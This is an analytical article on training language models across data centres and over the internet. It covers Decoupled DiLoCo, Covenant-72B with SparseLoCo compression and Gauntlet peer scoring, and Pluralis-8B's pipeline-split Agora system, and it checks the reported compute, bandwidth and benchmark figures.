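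Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners. Each learner has a full copy of the model and its own share of the text, and trains without waiting for the others. A central program, the synchroniser, holds the authoritative weights and performs the outer step. It does little arithmetic, so it runs on ordinary processors, which fail less often than AI chips.

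The learners and the synchroniser exchange the weights in 24 fragments of roughly equal size, with one fragment sent out and another returned at every step. After each step, a learner sends the synchroniser a short message with the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment's turn comes, the synchroniser collects it from the learners that have reported, merges the versions, applies the outer step and sends back the result. A learner that receives the new fragment overwrites its own version and continues training.

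The synchroniser needs a rule for when to stop waiting. It requires a minimum number of learners, the quorum, which Google usually set at one. Merging a single learner's work at a time would waste most of the others' effort, however, so the synchroniser also allows a grace window for late arrivals. The window uses time that would otherwise go spare:

slack = (permitted delay in steps × length of a step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

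Suppose a step takes 5 seconds and the merged fragment can arrive two steps late, so it has 10 seconds to arrive. If the quorum takes 1 second and synchronising takes 4, there are 5 seconds of slack. The synchroniser can wait for most of that time without delaying any learner.

Learners that have done more work get more influence. The weight of each contribution is

tokens × (tokens / steps)

so it depends both on how much text the learner has processed and on how much it processed in each step. A healthy learner that takes 24 steps of a million tokens each gets a weight of 24 (counting tokens in millions). One that has lost half its chips, and takes 24 steps of half a million, gets 6. A slow learner that manages 12 steps of a million gets 12, although it has processed no more text than the damaged one. The formula favours larger steps because each of them rests on a better estimate of the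 gradient.

After a short absence, a learner resumes training, and the next fragments bring it up to date. After a long absence, it copies the weights and the optimiser's records from a healthy learner while the other learners keep training.

### What Google measured and what it simulated

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's announcement of the method, compares it with ordinary data parallelism in three charts. Two are based on simulations, and only the comparison of model quality comes from real training.

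The average score on standard tests was 64.1% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% for ordinary training. This gap means little, because scores can vary by more than that between runs of the same method. In the paper's main experiment, which trained models with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, ordinarily trained models scored between 58.5% and 59.4% on image questions, depending only on which hardware failures the researchers simulated.

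Comparisons at other sizes are less even for images. On text questions, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight learners scored 62.8% against 62.5% at 5 billion weights, and 68.0% against 67.8% at 9 billion. On image questions, it scored 47.2% against 49.3% at 5 billion weights, where it was behind on all seven image tests, and 55.3% against 56.2% at 9 billion. These models trained on far less text than the model trained on a trillion tokens, which showed no difference. Mixture-of-experts models with 2.8 billion active weights also scored about level, even though each learner could balance the load among its experts only on its own data.

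The models then went through a short version of the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Google's researchers describe the results as comparable, though the scores differ considerably. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6% on a test of knowledge, against 21.4% for the ordinarily trained model, and 35.4% on school mathematics, against 23.8%. The researchers acknowledge that in 2025 Acker and colleagues found that a DiLoCo variant did worse than ordinary training, and that later training did not close the gap. The method evidently needs careful work to match ordinary training.

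The bandwidth figures, 0.84 gigabits per second against 198, are for a simulated training run with 5 billion weights and eight data centres. They assume one-second steps and chips that are busy 95% of the time. Part of the reduction comes from sending 4-bit values; with 16-bit values, Decoupled DiLoCo would need 3.3 gigabits per second. Longer steps leave more time for sending, so with five-second steps the figures fall to 0.17 and 40. A good home connection could nearly provide 0.17 gigabits per second, but this figure is for a model of modest size, and each participant would have to process a full training step in five seconds.

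The remaining chart, on hardware failures, compares Decoupled DiLoCo with a weak baseline, which makes its advantage look larger. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, one chip fails about every 26 seconds. The chips spend 88% of their time on useful training with Decoupled DiLoCo and 27% with ordinary data parallelism. The 27% is for a system that cannot resize itself after a failure. Google already has one that can drop the broken group of chips and continue with the rest, and it reaches 58% in the same simulation. The paper's conclusion uses this stronger baseline.

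The advantage also depends on the failure rate, which the researchers chose arbitrarily and describe as aggressive. Salpekar and colleagues reported a failure every 18 minutes among 100,000 chips at Meta, or one per chip every 3.4 years. With 150,000 chips, and still one failure per chip per year, the simulated figures are 98% for Decoupled DiLoCo and 88% for the system that can resize, which is a useful but much smaller gain.

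In the simulations, dividing a cluster into eight learners made it about as productive as a cluster one-eighth the size, because a failure stopped only one learner. To test how failures affect learning, the researchers simulated when chips would fail and removed the corresponding share of the work from real training runs on roughly a thousand chips. The resulting models were about as good as those trained without failures.

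Google also trained a 12-billion-weight model using eight learners spread across four regions of the United States, with connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was about as fast as one with all eight learners in the same data centre, because each exchange fitted within a single training step. Ordinary data parallelism over the same links was more than 20 times slower, according to Douillard. The paper calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

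The run nevertheless shows, with real machines, that a company can train a model of moderate size over ordinary links between data centres and lose almost no speed. However, Google owned every site, and frontier models are far larger.

### Machines that differ, and machines that come and go

Large companies also have reason to want a method that tolerates uneven hardware, because new chips reach different sites at different times and older ones remain useful for years. Epoch AI sees reusing old hardware and protecting against failures as a key motive for Google's and Meta's research in this area.

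Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested this with eight learners, four on each of two generations of Google's AI chips. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% of artificial variation in speed. They trained a model with 2 billion weights under three rules for waiting:

| Rule | Time spent on useful training | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
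| Wait for all eight learners | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Wait for one, with no grace window | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Wait for one, with a grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Without the grace window, the chips were never idle, but the model was much worse because the synchroniser usually merged one learner's work at a time. A short wait before merging restored the quality without slowing training. Chip utilisation alone is therefore a poor measure of success, and tests of asynchronous methods also need to compare the finished models.

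This test mixed two chip generations from one manufacturer, which differ less than the equipment volunteers would pool. In the earlier comparison of data-centre chips, an H100 was about eight times as fast as a V100, and gaming cards would widen the range further. A learner eight times slower than the rest would miss most grace windows, and its occasional contributions would be out of date. Every learner also needs enough memory for the whole model.

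In another experiment, four learners trained throughout and between one and twelve more joined at intervals, as if using chips that fall idle at night. The total computation stayed the same, so extra learners could shorten the run. With twelve, Decoupled DiLoCo finished in 62% of the original time, while ordinary data parallelism, which has to pause to bring in each newcomer, took 80%. With only one or two extra learners, ordinary training was slower than with none. The final quality was about the same in all cases. Decoupled DiLoCo's 62% matches the 62.5% expected if newcomers join without any delay, with half the work done at normal speed and half at four times that speed. A network of strangers, whose machines join and leave without warning, would probably not do quite so well.

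Such a network would also need to change the design. In Kryś and colleagues' terms, Decoupled DiLoCo is algorithmically centralised, since every contribution passes through one synchroniser, and whoever runs it controls the model. The synchroniser also accepts the learners' reports without checking them. Nobody inside Google has a reason to inflate these reports, but a participant in such a network who claimed twice as many tokens for the same number of steps would get four times the influence, because tokens count twice in the weighting formula.

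Pluralis' *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* replaces the global exchange in DiLoCo with gossip, a technique in which each machine exchanges results with only a few others and information spreads through the network over several rounds. The machines exchange weights while they continue training, and stop only to exchange gradients. Without a global exchange, a slow or broken machine no longer holds up the whole network.

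## Internet training runs in which every participant holds the whole model

Google owned every machine in its DiLoCo experiments and could trust them all. Other groups have trained models over the public internet on machines from many owners, with each participant holding a complete copy of the model. These runs are good evidence of how training works with real connections and participants, but weaker evidence of model quality, because nobody has trained the same models on the same text in a data centre for comparison.

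### Two runs with selected participants

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, its 10-billion-weight model, in 2024. Up to 14 peers, each with eight H100 chips, took part and exchanged results after every 100 local steps. The model was trained on a trillion tokens, which Epoch AI estimates took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI also estimates that it is about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model that took a similar amount of computation.

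Nous Research, another start-up, followed in 2025 with Consilience, which has 40 billion weights. Participants in the training exchanged results after every step but sent only a small, compressed part of each update. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token (two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass), so the first run, on 1.2 trillion tokens, needed about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Both organisers chose who could take part and kept their runs going over the internet, but neither got a strong model. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard tests on both models, which scored below Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on every one. Consilience had used more than three times as much computation as LLaMA-2-7B, yet it scored 24.2% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, which is no better than guessing.

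### The size of Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B, which the start-up Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is the most important of these runs. The model has 72.7 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware, which meant at least eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips, could join without approval. A blockchain called Bittensor kept the list of participants and paid them in cryptocurrency. Covenant AI has since broken with Bittensor. The network merged the work of at most 20 participants in each round, and 16.9 on average.

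By the same rule as before, training took

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The token count is an estimate. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* explains that peers send only pseudo-gradients, so nobody can count exactly how much text they process. The total can be checked roughly from the published settings. Each peer was meant to take 30 steps per round, each on 192 passages of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens per round. With an average of 16.9 peers over 6,190 rounds, that comes to 1.23 trillion tokens, slightly more than reported. Both token counts imply about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 used, a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 used and a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

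The hardware was also modest, since twenty peers of the minimum size have 160 chips, enough to fill little more than two modern 72-chip racks. At the planned pace, a single peer could have trained the model alone in about three and a half years. The network needed 91 days to complete 6,190 rounds of 21 minutes each, if nothing went wrong. The run began on 12 September 2025, and BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) dates the announcement to 10 March, six months later. Fine-tuning and testing account for some of the extra time, and interruptions probably explain some of the rest.

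These figures also suggest that Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate of the network's computing power, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, is too high. At that speed the whole run would have taken about six days. The batch sizes imply roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the estimate.

### Sending one value in 64

The peers trained with SparseLoCo, a variant of DiLoCo that Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-training with SparseLoCo*, designed for slow links. Each peer takes 30 local steps and works out its pseudo-gradient, Δ, as in DiLoCo. It then sends only the largest values and keeps the rest for later:

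c = β × e_old + Δ

s = Q(Top-k(c))

e_new = c − s

Here e is a running remainder that each peer keeps to itself, and β is 0.95. Top-k picks the k largest values, whether positive or negative, and Q rounds them to 2 bits. Every peer then averages the sent values, s, from all contributors and applies the result:

θ_new = θ_old − α × average(s)

The outer learning rate, α, was 1 for most of the run.

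Suppose, ignoring rounding, that a model has four weights and a peer may send only one value per round. Its first pseudo-gradient is (0.50, 0.20, −0.10, 0.05), so it sends 0.50 and keeps the other three values. If the next pseudo-gradient is (0.10, 0.20, −0.10, 0.05), the peer multiplies the values it kept by 0.95 and adds them to the new ones. This adds 0.19 to the second value, making it 0.39, the largest of the four, so the peer sends it. A small change that keeps pointing in the same direction therefore reaches the other peers, but late. Some information is lost, because a value that is never sent shrinks by half in about 14 rounds.

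The remainder also carries forward any error from rounding, so values can be rounded much more coarsely than in DiLoCo. In Google's test, simple rounding to 2 bits raised the loss by about a third. Sarfi and colleagues got the same loss with 2 bits as with 32, but training failed badly at 1 bit. The remainder replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum, since both accumulate changes from earlier rounds.

For Covenant-72B, the software divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest values from each. A sent value needs 2 bits for its size and 12 bits for its position in the block, since 2¹² = 4,096. The total is

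64 × 14 / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed value. Dividing 32 by 0.21875, the unrounded figure, gives the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues report. Against the 8-bit values of INTELLECT-1 the saving is about 37-fold. Most of the traffic consists of positions, and a cleverer code could in theory describe each one in 7.4 bits, but the team found that such codes took too long to run.

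Does so much compression harm the model? Sarfi and colleagues tested SparseLoCo against DiLoCo and ordinary training on the same text, with a model of 512 million weights and 50 steps between exchanges:

| Method | Share of values sent | Loss, 8 peers | Loss, 16 peers | Loss, 32 peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 2.81 | 2.87 | 2.93 |
| SparseLoCo | 12.5% | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 |
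| SparseLoCo | 6.25% | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.88 |
| SparseLoCo | 1.56% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 3.00 |

SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo when peers sent 6% or 12% of their values. At 1.56%, the share Covenant AI chose for its large run, SparseLoCo did worse than DiLoCo however many peers took part.

However, the test probably exaggerates the harm to a long run. It used about 10 billion tokens, which allows at most 50 rounds of exchange. A peer that sends one value in 64 can't send every weight even once in 50 rounds, while Covenant-72B had 6,190 rounds with shorter gaps between them. In a larger test, with 2 billion weights and 16 peers sending 6.25% of their values, the loss was 2.36, compared with 2.34 for ordinary training. Closing that gap would take about a fifth more computation, according to the trend that Charles and colleagues fitted. No such comparison exists for a model of 72 billion weights, because Sarfi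 and colleagues considered it too expensive.

### Do the reported speeds add up?

Each peer uploaded its values to its own storage space at Cloudflare, a large internet company, and the others downloaded them from there, so the peers never connected to one another directly. This avoids firewall problems and gives every contribution a reliable time stamp, but it makes the run depend on one company's service.

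Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the peers spent 94.5% of their time computing. They give this figure for nodes that download at no more than 500 megabits per second and upload at no more than 110. The reported communication time is inconsistent with these speeds.

At 0.22 bits per weight, each peer must upload about 16 gigabits, or 2 gigabytes, per round. The upload alone takes 145 seconds at 110 megabits per second, twice the reported total. A peer in a group of 20 must also download the other 19 contributions, about 302 gigabits, which takes another 10 minutes at 500 megabits per second. Communication would then last over 12 minutes, and the peers would compute only about 62% of the time.

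The discrepancy remains unexplained, but the figures would be much closer if the limits applied to each chip. Eight chips could together upload at 880 megabits per second and download at 4,000, reducing the total to 94 seconds with 20 contributors and about 81 with the average of 17. The effect would be the same if "megabits" were a misprint for "megabytes", since a byte is eight bits. But the paper gives limits only for each node, and Sarfi and colleagues report the same speeds and the same 70 seconds for a "test node" in a trial with a 70-billion-weight model.

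The 70-second figure is the easier of the two claims to believe. It agrees with a separate report by Covenant AI, early in the run, that communication took up 6% of the time. If the figure is right, a typical peer must have downloaded at around 4 gigabits per second, a speed that is common in data centres but rare in homes. The run is therefore good evidence that independent owners can train a model together from separate data centres over the public internet, but only weak evidence about home connections.

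The design would also need to change for a much larger group, because each peer downloads every other peer's contribution separately and the traffic grows with the number of peers. With 146 peers, each would download as much data as a full uncompressed copy of the model in every round. A central server could merge the contributions first, but every peer would then depend on it.

### Scoring the work of strangers

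A network that pays anyone who joins will attract people who want the money without doing the work. Covenant AI's answer is a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, tested on a model of 1.2 billion weights. Participants called validators, who put up cryptocurrency as a deposit, run the system. They check whether a peer's contribution, Δ, improves the model on a small sample of text, D:

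score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − b × Δ, D)

L is the loss and b is a small step size. If the loss is 2.500 before the contribution and 2.498 after it, the score is 0.002. A contribution that raises the loss gets a negative score.

Testing every peer in every round would take too long, so the validators in the trial tested only five at a time. The scores also vary a lot between rounds. Gauntlet therefore ranks the peers in each tested group against one another and updates a long-term rating for each peer, much as online games do for their players.

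This test alone wouldn't catch a peer that copied another peer's good work. Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of text, and the validator checks whether the peer's contribution helps more on that portion than on random text. An honest peer usually passes. A copier has trained on neither, so it sometimes passes and sometimes fails, and its results average out near zero. The system multiplies this average by the peer's rating, so a persistent copier earns almost nothing.

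Faster checks, which cover many more peers, detect late or badly formatted contributions. They also compare a few of each peer's weights with the validator's copy to see whether the peer has fallen behind. Each failure cuts the peer's running average by a quarter. The network then merges only the contributions of the highest-scoring peers. In the Covenant-72B run, it also rescaled each contribution towards the median size so that no peer could dominate the model with one very large update.

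The model trained in the trial scored about the same as one that Lidin and colleagues trained in the ordinary way. Both scored 51.0% on a test of common sense, and on simple science questions the trial model scored 59.2% and the ordinary one 58.9%. However, the peers in the trial may have used more text, an estimated 100 to 200 billion tokens compared with 120 billion for the ordinary model.

Gauntlet makes cheating less profitable but can't guarantee a sound model. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some malicious behaviour may escape the scoring and a peer can do damage once before its score falls. Their simulations included a peer that used twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind, but neither was malicious. A saboteur whose contribution improved predictions on ordinary text while planting a hidden flaw would presumably score well.

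The scoring also gives a lot of power to one participant. The validator with the largest deposit supplies the list of top peers and the saved copies of the model that newcomers start from. According to Covenant AI, validators sometimes ran out of memory during the Covenant-72B run, which caused peers to lose synchronisation. The run also needed human direction. Fewer peers joined than expected, so the team held the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps to fit in the planned amount of text. When progress later stalled, the team lowered the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65.

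Spare peers kept the run going when others dropped out. On average, 24.4 peers submitted work in each round, and the network used 16.9 of the submissions. If the peers whose work was not used were honest, about 30% of the computation was wasted.

At least 70 peers contributed over the whole run. Lidin and colleagues call this a lower bound because a registration on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. But one owner can also hold several registrations, so the number of independent owners could be well below 70. Gauntlet discourages people from submitting the same work twice under different names, but it doesn't stop someone with several servers from doing separate work on each.

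### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in data centres, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2. LLM360 is an open research project, and its K2 is not the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag a model chooses the most sensible ending to a short passage. The compute estimates use the 6-FLOP rule.

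| Model | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 1 trillion | 0.6 × 10²³ | 44.8% | 70.3% | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1% | 63.7% | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| K2 | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 53.8% | 82.9% | 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 57.4% | 84.3% | 65.6% |

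Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less computation than either. These results are a large advance on the earlier internet runs and make a serious hidden failure in the training unlikely.

The comparison doesn't establish that internet training preserves quality. Covenant AI used a carefully filtered collection of web text that became available only in 2024, and better text could have offset a loss from compression. The team says that SparseLoCo improved some of these scores in small experiments against ordinary training on the same text, but the full-size comparison has no such control. The MMLU result also depends heavily on the last 90 rounds, when the peers switched to a richer mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. The score rose from 62.5% to 67.1% in that phase, before which Covenant-72B was behind both of the other models.

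Covenant AI then trained the model further, offline rather than on the network, to make it a chat assistant. The assistant followed instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. It scored 63.9% on a test of school mathematics, between LLaMA-2-70B's 52.2% and K2's 79.0%, but came last of the three on a set of difficult reasoning problems.

The models in the comparison are also old. LLaMA-2-70B came out in July 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B, and K2's technical report dates from January 2025. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, judged that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. Covenant-72B is much less capable than the strongest models of late 2026, which could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

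### Who can afford to join

Lidin and colleagues describe the run as training over "commodity internet". The connections may be ordinary, but each peer needs an expensive server with eight B200 GPUs to be competitive. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the rent for such a server at about $50 an hour in mid-2026, or $36,000 a month. At that rate, 24 peers working for 91 days would cost about $2.6 million. This is cheap for a model of its size, but very few individuals could pay for even one peer. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos runs a rival project on Bittensor, argues that almost nobody can join a network that is "permissionless" on these terms. Covenant AI acknowledges the server requirement in *Checkpoint-One* and says it is working to reduce it.

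The payment rules also favour strong peers. In the original version of Gauntlet, rewards grow with the square of a peer's lead over the lowest score, so a peer with twice the lead earns four times as much. Lidin and colleagues chose this rule so that someone with ten chips would combine them in one strong peer instead of registering ten weak ones.

Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, also from Macrocosmos, point out that memory is the larger obstacle. Every peer has to hold all the weights, the optimiser's records and, in SparseLoCo, a remainder as large as the model. Covenant AI already had to move the optimiser's records and the remainder on and off the chips in turn. Adding peers speeds up training but doesn't make room for a bigger model.

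In April 2026 BlockEden.xyz reported plans for a successor with a trillion weights on the same part of Bittensor. If each peer still had to hold the whole model, and memory needs grew in proportion to its size, the minimum for each peer would rise from 8 B200s to about 110, which is a small data centre. The network might still have many owners.

Macrocosmos has trained a model over the internet with more weights than Covenant-72B. Its Orion-100B has 100 billion, which the company divided among single rented chips in five American data centres. Macrocosmos stopped training after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of cost. By the 6-FLOP rule, this took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, some 700 times less than Covenant-72B, so the run was a test of the engineering and did not produce a useful model. The company also chose and rented all the machines itself.

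A compromise between the two designs may be possible. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined SparseLoCo with a model split into stages, so that several smaller participants could jointly hold one copy while better-equipped peers each held their own. Compressing the traffic between stages did only modest harm, and less when they compressed it only for the copies that needed it. Their largest model had a billion weights, about a seventieth as many as Covenant-72B.

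## Internet training on home graphics cards, with the model divided among participants

Each participant in the Covenant-72B run had to hold the whole model. If each machine holds only a few layers, one graphics card is enough to take part, and the size of the model depends on the group's combined memory. Long pointed out in 2024 that a layer of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model takes up about 2 gigabytes, and a high-end gaming card has 24. But the machines then have to exchange data in the middle of every calculation, instead of once every 20 minutes.

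Ryabinin and colleagues worked out the basic design, SWARM, in 2023. An ordinary pipeline stops when any machine in it fails. SWARM puts several interchangeable machines at each stage and sends each batch along a partly random route through them. If a machine disappears, later batches go another way, and the system rebalances the remaining machines. Ryabinin and colleagues used it to train a model with a billion weights on T4 chips, which the cloud provider could take back at any time, over links of less than 200 megabits per second. (The model used the same weights in several layers. Without this sharing, it would have had about 13 billion.)

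Pluralis Research's Agora system takes its routing directly from SWARM, according to the company's *What is Agora?*. In May and June 2026, Pluralis used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, in a run that outsiders could join with a single graphics card.

### One batch through seven stages

Agora divides the 32 layers of Pluralis-8B into a head of six layers, five body stages of four layers each, and a tail of six. Several machines, called workers, hold copies of each stage. Other machines, called trainers, fetch text and carry it from stage to stage. Trainers hold no weights and need no graphics card.

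A trainer sends one passage of 4,096 tokens to a worker in the head stage, favouring fast workers with little work waiting. The worker runs the passage through its six layers and returns the results, known as activations. The trainer sends these to a worker in the first body stage, and continues stage by stage to the tail, which computes the loss. The trainer then sends gradients back through the same workers in reverse order. Each worker computes the gradients for its own weights and keeps them. Workers don't store anything about a passage between the forward and backward steps, so they have to repeat the forward calculation before doing the backward one. This takes more computing time, but it saves memory and makes a lost worker easy to replace.

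A passage is in only one of the seven stages at a time, so a single trainer would leave the other six idle. The run used 745 trainers at once.

The workers in each stage keep a shared count of the passages they have processed. When the count reaches 2,048 passages, or 8.4 million tokens, each worker updates its weights using only its own gradients. The copies of a stage therefore drift apart, as they do in DiLoCo. To limit the drift, the workers in a stage average 5% of their weights with each other every 20 steps. They choose a different 5% each time, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. This requires a worker in a body stage to send about 1.45 gigabits every 17 minutes.

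Training continues during the averaging, so a worker's weights have usually moved by the time the average arrives. The worker therefore applies only the correction:

w_new = w_now + (average − w_sent)

Suppose a worker sends a weight of 1.00, trains until the weight is 0.97, and then receives an average of 0.96. The new value is 0.97 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.93. If the worker had adopted the average instead, it would have lost the progress it made after sending the weight.

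Avraham and colleagues adopted this scheme after an earlier Pluralis run, Node0, in which the copies exchanged compressed gradients at every step and waiting for those exchanges became the main bottleneck. Because the copies drift apart, the backward pass for each passage must go through the same workers as the forward pass. When they let other copies handle the backward pass in a test with a billion-weight model, the loss was about 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps.

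### Shrinking the traffic between stages

In Pluralis-8B, the activations for one passage consist of 5,120 numbers for each of 4,096 tokens, or 671 megabits. Sending them at 200 megabits per second would take 3.4 seconds, while a typical worker in a body stage processes the passage in 0.28 seconds.

Methods that compress gradients don't work well when the model is divided among participants. Errors in the gradients sent by copies of a model can average out, as *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains, but an error in the activations goes straight into the next layer's calculation and can grow from layer to layer. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) tested standard methods, including sending only the largest values, and found that none could train a model at 100-fold compression.

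Their alternative relies on the way language models are built. For each token, the model keeps a running list of numbers, and every layer adds something to it. Suppose that each layer may add only combinations of the same few fixed directions. Then the sum of all the additions is also a combination of those directions, and a machine can describe it with one number per direction. The sender computes

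c = (x − e) × U

and the receiver recovers the full list as

x = e + c × Uᵀ

Here x is the token's list of 5,120 numbers, and e is a fixed starting list that depends only on which token it is, so the receiver can look it up. U holds the roughly 51 permitted directions, and every machine has a copy.

In a simplified example, each token is a list of three numbers that can change only along the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). A token starts as (1, 2, 3) and becomes (1.3, 2.4, 3) after several layers. The difference, (0.3, 0.4, 0), is 0.5 times the permitted direction, so the sender transmits only 0.5 and the receiver rebuilds all three numbers. In Pluralis-8B, 51 numbers replace 5,120, which cuts traffic by a factor of 100.

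Pluralis describes the compression as lossless. The transfer loses no information, but only because the model itself is restricted. In the first 26 of its 32 layers, everything the model computes about a token from the surrounding text has to fit in about 51 numbers. The restriction also reduces the number of weights, which would be about 12 billion in an unrestricted model of the same dimensions.

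Some evidence suggests that this does little harm. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that these matrices tend to settle into a small number of directions during ordinary training. When they trained a model with 640 million weights on 12 billion tokens, its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, was 12.53 with the restriction and 12.61 without it. In a larger test, they spread an 8-billion-weight model over 64 data-centre cards in four regions, with links as slow as 60 megabits per second. It trained as fast as it did within one region, whereas the uncompressed version was 13 times slower.

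But *ResBM* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects that these results come from fairly short training. Pluralis-8B was trained on 58 tokens per weight, about three times as many as the 640-million-weight model, but nobody has trained an unrestricted version of it for comparison.

The restriction also has to be in place from the start, so the method can't simply be applied to an existing model. Pluralis has since announced a way to adapt open-weight models without changing their design, and reports that it runs over 40 times as fast as uncompressed training on links of about 200 megabits per second.

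### How the run went

The run lasted 40 days and covered 500 billion tokens. It took 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, about half as much as INTELLECT-1 and a sixteenth as much as Covenant-72B. That averages 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly what 22 of Meta's chips achieved when training Llama 3.

In all, 176 operators contributed 330 machines, with about 60 connected at any one time. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including machines that left and came back. Despite this turnover, the network processed a steady 170,000 tokens per second. It processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations its chips could in theory perform, 63% of the figure for a similar model on a central cluster of H100s.

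They judged the model by its training loss because they aimed to match central training, not to build a leading model. The final loss was 2.41. They also trained the same model on a reliable cluster, with the same compression and partial averaging, and its loss was slightly lower. They plot the gap but give no figure for it, and they stopped the central run after 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. This is good evidence that unreliable machines did little harm over those steps. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of compression, since both runs used it.

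Training of Pluralis-8B also stopped early. The learning rate was due to fall gradually over 154,900 steps and was still above 60% of its peak when training stopped, so the loss would probably have fallen further if the run had finished.

Avraham and colleagues tested how well the system tolerated uneven and failing workers, using a billion-weight model. In one test, they slowed some workers' connections until the fastest worker in a stage processed ten times as many passages as the slowest. The loss stayed close to that of a run with equal workers. In another test, they made workers fail during averaging. Progress slowed badly while fewer than about 85% of the expected workers completed each round, then recovered once the faulty workers had gone. Agora's workers therefore shut down if they fail two rounds out of three. The 85% figure is only a rough guide, because it comes from a single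 experiment with one small model.

These tests covered accidental failure. Agora's admission server checks that newcomers run unmodified software, but the documentation from Avraham and colleagues lists defences against deliberate sabotage as "not yet implemented". *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a way to verify the work of each stage in this kind of training.

### Who could join, and who did most of the work

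Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, 80 gigabytes of system memory, a download speed of 200 megabits per second and a network delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. Many homes with fast broadband could meet the network requirements. A shorter delay increased the amount of work a machine did, but a faster connection made no difference. Machines with the shortest delays processed 98 passages a minute and those near the 80-millisecond limit processed 58, although better cards accounted for part of the difference.

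The description "home graphics cards" is only partly accurate. Of the contributor machines, 55% had gaming cards (the RTX 4090 or 5090), 22% had the L40S, a data-centre card, and the rest had workstation cards. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer has, so many of the gaming cards were probably in rented servers.

Firewalls are another obstacle. Luo and colleagues dropped a plan to split a model's layers among universities because of them, and Agora turned away machines that other machines couldn't reach.

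Even with these contributors, Pluralis supplied most of the computing. It ran the first 5,000 steps alone, and afterwards kept the head and tail to itself. Avraham and colleagues give figures for each stage during a stable part of the run:

| Part of the model | Layers | Pluralis' machines | Contributors' machines | Capacity (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of capacity used for training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
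| Head | 6 | 8 | 0 | 4,030 | 39% |
| Five body stages | 20 | 20 | about 60 | 27,658 | 19–22% |
| Tail | 6 | 16 | 0 | 8,061 | 36% |

The head and tail account for 30% of the capacity. If Pluralis' machines in the body stages had the same cards as those in the head, the company supplied about 56% of the total capacity. It probably did a larger share of the work, around 65%, because the head and tail used their chips more efficiently. A snapshot of the public dashboard from Avraham and colleagues shows that, early in the run, Pluralis supplied 92% of the computing power and ran all the trainers.

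The contributors' share is still substantial, and the run shows that single cards with many owners can do useful work on a model of this size. It doesn't show that the contributors could have trained the model without Pluralis, and Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

### Can anyone copy the model?

Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds all the weights. Each contributor's machine held one body stage, and contributors couldn't join the head or tail, so none of them held all the weights. Pluralis did, because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of the weights every 500 steps.

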